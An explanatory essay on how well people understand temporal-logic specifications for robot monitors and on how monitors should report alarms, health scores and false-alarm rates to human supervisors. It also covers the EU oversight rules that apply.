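People can misread even a single formula, before they have to imagine every possible run. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand single LTL formulas. They surveyed 90 students to find promising questions, then put the best ones to 57 students, 29 researchers with LTL experience and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. In these later rounds, the students got 23% to 24% wrong when translating formulas into English, and the researchers got 15% wrong. When translating English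 into formulas, the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%.

One formula that caught both students and researchers concerns a panel with a red light:

Red ⇒ X X X Red,

where X stands for "next". Many readers took it to mean that whenever the red light is on, it is on again three steps later. But the formula has no "always", so it applies only to the first observation. Consider a run in which the light is

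off, on, off, off, off, and off from then on.

The light is off at the first observation, so the run satisfies the formula whatever happens later. If the formula began with "always", the run would violate it, because the light is on at the second observation and off at the fifth.

The same slip would disable a robot's monitor. Suppose an engineer writes

person within 3 m ⇒ X (brakes on)

and forgets the "always". If nobody is near the robot at the first observation, the monitor reports "satisfied" immediately. That verdict is irrevocable, so the monitor never checks the rule again.

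Several other misunderstandings kept coming back:

- **"Until" without an end.** In LTL, "brakes on until the path is clear" requires the path to become clear at some point. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud read "until" as if the second event need never happen.
- **"Until" as a switch.** Some readers thought the brakes must also go off when the path clears. The formula doesn't require that.
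- **"Eventually" as "the first time".** Asked to say that the red light is on in exactly one state, some people wrote F (Red ∧ X G ¬Red). This allows the light to flash many times, as long as there is a last time. Four of the researchers' formulas contained an error of this sort.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later extended the survey to a version of LTL for runs that end, which suits recorded robot runs. The shares of wrong answers were:

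| Group | Does this run satisfy the formula? | Describe the formula in English | Write the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 students on a course about self-programming agents (finite runs) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers, mostly from a symposium on the logic (finite runs) | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 24 students on an embedded systems course (ordinary LTL) | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so results can be reliably compared only within a row. In every row, judging a single run was easiest and writing a formula was hardest. After a lecture, an earlier class in the agents course correctly answered 92% of the questions on ordinary LTL, which suggests that well-prepared students can learn to read short formulas. But the students were not asked to judge whether every run a formula allows would be acceptable, which an approver must do.

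### Are behavioural rules easier to check?

Both STL experiments combined a safety requirement (avoid the red players) with a task (reach the flag or goal). Participants judged each specification as a whole, so a wrong answer doesn't show which part they misread. Neither team reports separate results for the two parts. Six participants in 2024 described checking the parts separately. One of them imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and, if it couldn't get caught, checked whether it could still reach the goal in time. This is a sensible way to look for bad runs, but nobody measured whether it improved accuracy or worked better for one part than the other.

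The LTL errors don't show that behavioural rules are easier to get right either. The distance rule and the speed limit both need an "always", and a missing or unnecessary "always" was the most common error when people wrote formulas. People who misread "until" can miss a task property's requirement that something eventually happens. The error counts depend on which questions the researchers asked, so they don't show which kind of property is harder.

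Length did not predict accuracy in either STL experiment, although the 2023 data showed a slight trend towards more mistakes on longer and more deeply nested specifications. Kaufman and colleagues likewise found that complexity didn't explain why programmers missed incorrect assertions. However, the shortest STL specification had 17 symbols, while "G (speed ≤ 1.5)" has about six, so the experiments provide little evidence about the very short rules that make behavioural monitoring look attractive. The red-light formula shows that people, including researchers, can still misread a short rule.

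The game also demanded more than the approver of a single behavioural rule has to judge. A specification counted as valid only if it guaranteed a win, but nobody expects the distance rule to guarantee a delivery. People might do much better than 45% or 65% if the question were only whether a rule lets the robot come within 2 metres of somebody. A fair test would use pairs such as

G[0,600] (distance to people ≥ 2) and F[0,600] (distance to B ≤ 0.5),

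which are equally long and differ mainly in whether something must always hold or happen once. Until somebody runs such a test, the claim that people find behavioural rules easier to understand remains a guess.

Behavioural rules can be reused, which is an advantage however readable they are. A factory can use the same distance rule for every delivery, so it can justify having several people spend a day looking for faults in it. But any mistake they miss will affect every delivery.

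### What could help the approver

Replacing symbols with words did not significantly improve results in the 2023 experiment. FRET lets engineers write requirements in structured English, so they don't have to write the formula themselves, which is the step where the LTL surveys found the most errors. However, none of these experiments tested FRET's structured English, and the person approving a requirement still has to imagine what it allows.

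Language models can now add explanations to formal specifications. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes two aids for people who don't know temporal logic: brief explanations that link each part of a requirement to a part of the formula, and timelines that show the order of events. The experiment with programmers is a reason to be cautious about explanations, because even accurate comments brought no significant improvement. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54%, significantly lower than with an accurate comment, yet participants felt more confident than those who had no comment.

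Example runs seem more promising if software chooses them. When ten programmers thought aloud, they usually used a failing example to confirm a suspicion they already had. Software could show such an example to an approver who has no such suspicion. Hurley and colleagues suggest using STL's robustness value to generate runs that only just satisfy the specification. For the distance rule, this would produce a run in which the robot passes somebody at 2.01 metres, and the approver could decide whether that is far enough. The method would work less well for deadlines, because a robot that reaches the middle of station B at the last second can score as highly as one that arrives early. The software would have to search for late arrivals separately.

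Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that people can't simply approve a single specification they are shown. They propose this for future research and report no results.

Training could target the known misconceptions. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses examples such as whether "x until y" requires x to become false when y becomes true, and Greenman and colleagues offer a free online LTL tutor. In their 2022 paper, they warn that, according to education research, explaining a concept correctly is rarely enough to remove a misconception, and that active exercises work better.

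Software could also spare people from reading the formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels example runs and answers questions in ordinary language, and the software works out a formula from the answers. For the kit-carrying robot, the software might ask whether a run that passes a worker at 1.9 metres is acceptable. This seems to suit people's abilities, since judging a single run was the easiest task in the LTL surveys. But the method has not yet been tested with human users, and the paper leaves handling wrong labels to future work.

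## What should a monitor report to a human supervisor?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the supervisor may have only minutes or seconds to notice it, understand what is wrong, decide what to do and do it. Suppose the kit-carrying robot gets stuck behind a pallet, and the monitor raises an alarm 450 seconds into a 600-second delivery. If the supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice the alarm, 40 to find the robot on camera and 30 to choose a response, only 60 seconds remain for somebody to move the pallet and for the robot to finish its drive.

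*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns sudden physical hazards to automatic protection rather than a human supervisor, because people react too slowly to prevent many collisions and falls. It describes people as better suited to handling ambiguous situations, authorising actions and choosing how to recover.

### Three kinds of report

A monitor could send the supervisor at least three kinds of message about the kit-carrying robot:

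| Report | Example | What the supervisor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Task will fail | "The kit will probably not reach B in time" | why, and whether anything can be done |
| Rule broken | "1.7 m from a person in aisle 3" | whether the person is all right, and whether it will happen again |
| Performance is degrading | "Robot health 45%" | what is wrong, and whether it matters for this delivery |

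*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. It distinguishes information that keeps people aware of the robot's state from alerts and recommendations that guide a decision. A health value on a screen belongs to the first group. If it is also meant to prompt action, the supervisor needs to know at what value to act and what to do.

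A monitor needs a model of the robot and its surroundings to predict that a task will fail. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the robot simulates its task many times before it starts. It compares the outcomes with what the user wants, such as arrival within 60 seconds, and reports its confidence on a scale from "very bad" to "very good".

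Repeating the simulations constantly would take too much computation, so the robot repeats them only after a surprising observation. An observation is surprising if the total probability of all less likely outcomes is below a threshold, such as 0.05. Suppose the model predicts that the kit-carrying robot's distance from station B after a minute will follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the robot is 31 metres away, the total is about 0.62, so it does not repeat the simulations. If it is 35 metres away, the total is about 0.01, so it runs them again and updates its report.

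Conlon and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real robot, and showed in a small demonstration how a supervisor might use the reports. They did not measure whether the reports improve supervisors' decisions.

### Robot vitals

Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, developed a way to report degrading performance. They took the idea from hospitals, where staff combine pulse, temperature and other vital signs into a score that shows how ill a patient is. Their five robot vitals each produce a "probability of suffering" between 0 and 1. The team set the formulas by hand after preliminary trials, mainly with the Husky, a wheeled robot for rough ground:

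| Vital | Sign of trouble | Probability of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance to the goal | the robot stands still or moves away from its goal | high if the recent pattern doesn't resemble steady progress |
| Vertical jerk | jolts that could tip the robot over | rises with the size of the jolt |
| Change in localisation error | two position estimates keep drifting apart, for example because the wheels are spinning on the spot | 0.2 per second, reaching 1 after 5 seconds |
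| Speed | the robot is almost stationary or exceeds its top speed | 0.32 after 2 seconds, 0.98 after 5 |
| Laser scanner noise | the scanner's picture of the surroundings is unreliable | 0.18 at a noise variance of 0.7, 0.88 at 1.4 |

The distance vital checks progress on the task because it depends on the robot's current goal, while the other four check behaviour wherever the robot is going. A report that performance is degrading therefore combines information about the task and the robot's behaviour. An earlier paper by Ramesh, Chiou and Stolkin (2021), also called *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, used a partly different set of vitals that included changes in signal strength and how quickly the robot covered new ground.

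To combine the vitals, the team adds the probabilities and normalises the sum, which in the simplest case gives their average, P. The robot's health over a period is then the sum over time of

P log P,

the negative of a quantity that information theorists call entropy. The intention is that health falls as the robot's problems get worse, but the formula doesn't always do this. P log P is 0 when P is 0, reaches its lowest value when P is about 0.37, and rises back to 0 when P is 1. An invented example, using the published formulas and natural logarithms, shows the effect at single moments:

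| Situation | Distance | Jerk | Localisation | Speed | Scanner | Average P | P log P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving normally | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Wheels spinning for 2 s | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.33 |
| Wheels spinning for 5 s | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.31 |
| The same, with a noisy scanner | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.75 | −0.22 |

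From the second row to the last, the robot's condition gets worse while its health value improves. A designer could display the average P instead, which doesn't have this problem. The published constants for jerk also need checking, because the team wants a probability close to 1 at a jerk of 0.5, but their formula gives about 0.15.

### What the robot experiments showed

Ramesh and Stolkin's team tested the health value on a Husky robot that drove itself from one point to another. In simulation, they added uneven ground, seven seconds of scanner noise or both, with 15 runs at each level of difficulty. With neither problem, the robot took 40 seconds on average and had an average health of −0.7. With both, average health fell to between −1.22 and −1.48. Across all runs, the robot tended to take longer when its health was lower (rank correlation −0.93).

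The team then made 14 runs at each of three levels with a real Husky, using obstacles, a rubber mat that hindered turning, and scanner noise. This robot had no sensor for jerk, so its health was calculated from four vitals. The correlation was −0.77. The robot failed to finish five of the 42 runs, and its health dropped below −1.4 when it was stuck or failing. The strong correlations suggest that the robot was rarely in the range where the formula gives misleading results.

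These correlations are less impressive than they look, because two of the vitals directly measure whether the robot is moving and getting closer to its goal. A robot that stands still for ten seconds gets a lower health value and also arrives later. The team also compared completion time with health averaged over the whole run, which a supervisor can't see until the run is over. They don't report how many failures an alarm at −1.4 would have caught, how early it would have sounded or how often it would have been false. Health also dipped in the easiest real-world condition when the robot slowed to plan a route around obstacles, but then recovered without help.

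### The health-bar pilot

*Robot Health Indicator* (Ramesh, Englund and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can use this value by displaying it as a coloured bar like those in video games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bar was green above 0.7, amber between 0.5 and 0.7, and red below 0.5. Eight people supervised a simulated Husky in a search-and-rescue setting, once with the bar and once without. They could let the robot drive itself or take over with a joystick. As a distraction, they also had to judge whether pairs of 3D objects on a second screen were the same.

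| Measure | With bar | Without bar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unhealthy time in which the person was steering | 64.6% | 45.2% | 0.02 |
| Share of the run in which the robot was unhealthy (below 0.7) | 61.9% | 78.0% | 0.17 |
| Correct answers on the object task | 90.1% | 94.6% | 0.02 |
| Reported mental demand (0 to 100) | 80.6 | 80.0 | 0.89 |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the bar made no difference. Completion times were almost identical.

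People with the bar took over more when the robot was unhealthy, but they did worse on the object task. Ramesh and Englund's team had expected the bar to reduce the effort of deciding when to take over, but they conclude that the bar increased it. They also say that taking over more often reduces the overall risk of failure. The drop in unhealthy time is consistent with that claim, but with eight participants it could easily be chance. Even the two significant results are tentative, because the team made 13 comparisons. If those were independent and the bar had no effect, there would still be about a 49% chance of at least one p value below 0.05. Each condition also seems to have had its own arena, so a difference in difficulty between the arenas could explain part of the results.

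Before the trials, participants said what they thought the bar meant, and one took it for a timer. Afterwards, most preferred having the bar, but three felt that its colours sometimes didn't match the robot's condition. One knew what to do about red and green but not about amber.

The same research group then studied people supervising several robots, with cues that used more than one sense. *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming* (Ramesh, 2025) reports that these cues significantly improved task performance and reduced the overall risk of failure without adding to people's workload. These results are better than the pilot's, perhaps because a supervisor of several robots benefits more from being told which one needs help. The value can also control the robot without a person reading it. *Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots* (Braun, Ramesh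 and colleagues, 2023) used it in simulation to shift control automatically between the person and the robot.

### What a single number hides

An average P of 0.2 can mean that the scanner is useless and everything else is perfect, or that all five vitals are slightly off. In the first case somebody should stop the robot and clean the scanner, but in the second, waiting may be enough. The supervisor can't tell from the bar which case it is. The number also doesn't show when a vital is missing, as jerk was on the real Husky.

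None of the vitals measures distance to people, so the kit-carrying robot's health value stays high if it drives smoothly past a worker 1 metre away. Vitals also don't show whether degradation will affect the outcome, as Conlon and colleagues point out. The robot might have a noisy scanner for the last 3 metres of its route and still deliver on time.

A simple remedy is to show the cause next to the number, for example "health 45%: wheels slipping for 4 seconds". How much more to show depends on the supervisor. In the pilot, experienced robot operators tended to want more information, while novices relied more on the colours, though with so few participants this is only a hint.

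### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a monitor catches every failure and falsely alarms on 10% of good runs. The factory makes 1,000 deliveries, of which 50 fail. The monitor then raises

50 + 0.10 × 950 = 145 alarms,

of which 50 / 145, or 34%, are real. About two in three alarms are false, even though the monitor never misses a failure.

The share of real alarms depends heavily on how often the robot fails. In a test where half the runs are failures, 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. If the factory improves the robot until only 10 deliveries in 1,000 fail, the share drops to 9%. More reliable robots therefore need monitors with lower false alarm rates. With 50 failures in 1,000 deliveries, half the alarms would be real if the false alarm rate were about 5%.

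Whether 34% is good enough depends on how long it takes to check an alarm and how much time is saved by catching a failure early. If each check takes two minutes, checking 145 alarms takes almost five hours, more than three of them spent on good runs. But if catching a failure early saves half an hour, checking an alarm saves about ten minutes on average, more than the two it takes, so the supervisor should still check every one.

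The 10% may also be wrong. For the chair-pushing robot that Agia and colleagues tested, it came from one false alarm in ten good runs. A 95% confidence interval for one in ten extends from 0.25% to 44.5%:

| True false alarm rate | False alarms in 950 good runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | about 2 | 95% |
| 10% | 95 | 34% |
| 44.5% | about 423 | 11% |

Ten good runs therefore can't show whether the supervisor will be able to trust nearly every alarm or only one in nine.

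Behavioural monitors can also raise many false alarms. The distance monitor that misread one reading in 10,000 would raise false alarms in about 450 of the 1,000 deliveries.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means leaving the system alone when it is silent. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. The 32 students in the study used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded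 falsely but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

| Alarm | Ability to tell failures from normal trials (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 3.20 |
| Many misses | 2.61 |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 |

Students with many false alarms did significantly worse than those with no alarm. While the alarm was silent, they also steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. So false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance. In this group, 56% of alarms were real, a higher share than in the factory example. But the students heard a false alarm in 80% of normal trials, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of a 10% false-alarm rate.

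This task did not involve a robot, but Dixon and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people flew simulated drones and monitored gauges or searched for targets. Those experiments also suggested that false alarms do more harm than misses, though the evidence was statistically weak.

Other studies disagree. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, but they did better at their other task. That paper concludes that designers can justify more false alerts because misses appear harmful. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, people did better with alarms that sometimes missed failures than with none, but the least reliable alarm, which was about 69% reliable, took more of their attention and hurt their performance on a concurrent task. Factory managers therefore can't assume that either kind of error is always worse.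 Which is worse depends partly on how easily supervisors can check the robot for themselves. If a camera shows the aisle, checking a false alarm takes a few seconds, but if somebody has to walk there, people may soon stop checking.

With several robots, a supervisor must also divide their attention among alarms. *Show Me What's Wrong*, by Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), describes a model that estimates how many robots one person can manage from how long a robot can run unattended and how long it takes to help it. If the kit-carrying robot can run for five minutes and needs one minute of help, a supervisor could manage six such robots. But robots sometimes need help at the same time, and people need time to work out what is happening. When researchers included these waiting times, the manageable number fell by 36% to 67%, which would leave two to four robots.

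A monitor could show the supervisor only the most urgent alarm. *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* compared this with showing all alarms and showing none in a simulated search for victims. The area searched and the number of victims found did not differ, but people who saw all the alarms detected robot failures faster. In two further experiments, *Task switching and single vs multiple alarms* found that directing people to one robot at a time worked less well than predicted, and suggests that switching tasks may be easier when people choose for themselves. These results favour a visible list of alarms, perhaps sorted by urgency, over a display that hides all but one.

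Bahodi and colleagues tested explicit warnings with novices who watched three or six simulated robots, one of which strayed from its route every five seconds. The novices tended to fixate on the warnings. Fixating on them helps if the monitor catches every problem, but it could draw attention away from a robot whose problem the monitor has missed.

### Five decisions for every alarm

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, proposes that designers settle five things for each monitored condition. Applied to the distance rule and the delivery, with invented numbers, they might be:

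| | Behaviour: distance | Task: delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | the robot stays at least 2 m from people | the right kit reaches B within 600 s |
| Signal and update rate | distance to the nearest person, 10 times a second | position once a second, barcode scan at B, separate clock |
| Threshold | reading below 2.2 m, to allow for a scanner error of 0.2 m | no scan after 450 s, or predicted arrival after 600 s |
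| Response and deadline | the robot begins braking within 0.1 s; a person checks the aisle before it restarts | a person clears the route or sends another kit before 600 s |
| Responsible | safety controller for braking, shift safety officer for the restart | logistics supervisor |

The deadlines limit what a person can do in each job. Nobody can read a message and brake the robot within a tenth of a second, so the distance report is useful to the safety officer mainly after the robot has stopped. The logistics supervisor has 150 seconds, which is enough time to affect the outcome if the message explains the problem. Naming one responsible person also keeps two people who see the alarm from each assuming that the other is dealing with it.

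The proposal also lists what a person needs to know when taking over: the robot's current state, the hazard, the task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left. For the delivery, the message might read "Robot 4, carrying kit 218 to B, blocked by a pallet in aisle 3. 150 seconds left. Side aisle takes 110 seconds. Camera can't see beyond the pallet." This is longer than "task will fail", but it saves the supervisor from looking up each fact.

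Monitors can fail too, so the designer has to decide what happens when a signal stops. If the scanner sends no reading for half a second, the robot should stop and report "distance unknown". Reporting "rule broken" would send the safety officer to look for an incident that may not have happened, and reporting nothing would suggest the aisle was clear.

Some problems become visible only over time. The proposal mentions repeated replanning and frequent activation of safety filters as signs that the safety margin is shrinking. If the kit-carrying robot brakes for a person once, the safety officer may only need to let it restart. If it brakes 20 times a day at the same corner, the factory should probably change the route. A daily summary would show the pattern better than 20 separate alarms.

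### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article sets no maximum false alarm rate, but a provider would struggle to argue that supervisors can interpret alarms correctly if nobody has measured how many are false.

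Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The manufacturer has to check how the amended Act classifies a robot's AI, because that determines whether Article 14 applies.

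The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor must get a full and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and be alerted to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. A health bar alone would hardly meet these requirements. An alarm about the distance rule fits them well, but a delivery that is merely late would probably not require an alert.

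Under the regulation, the supervisor can use this function only to start or stop the machine remotely or to move it to a safe position and state. If the function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. A factory that relies on the function for the kit-carrying robot therefore has to make sure the robot stops when the function fails, even if the robot could have finished its delivery without help.
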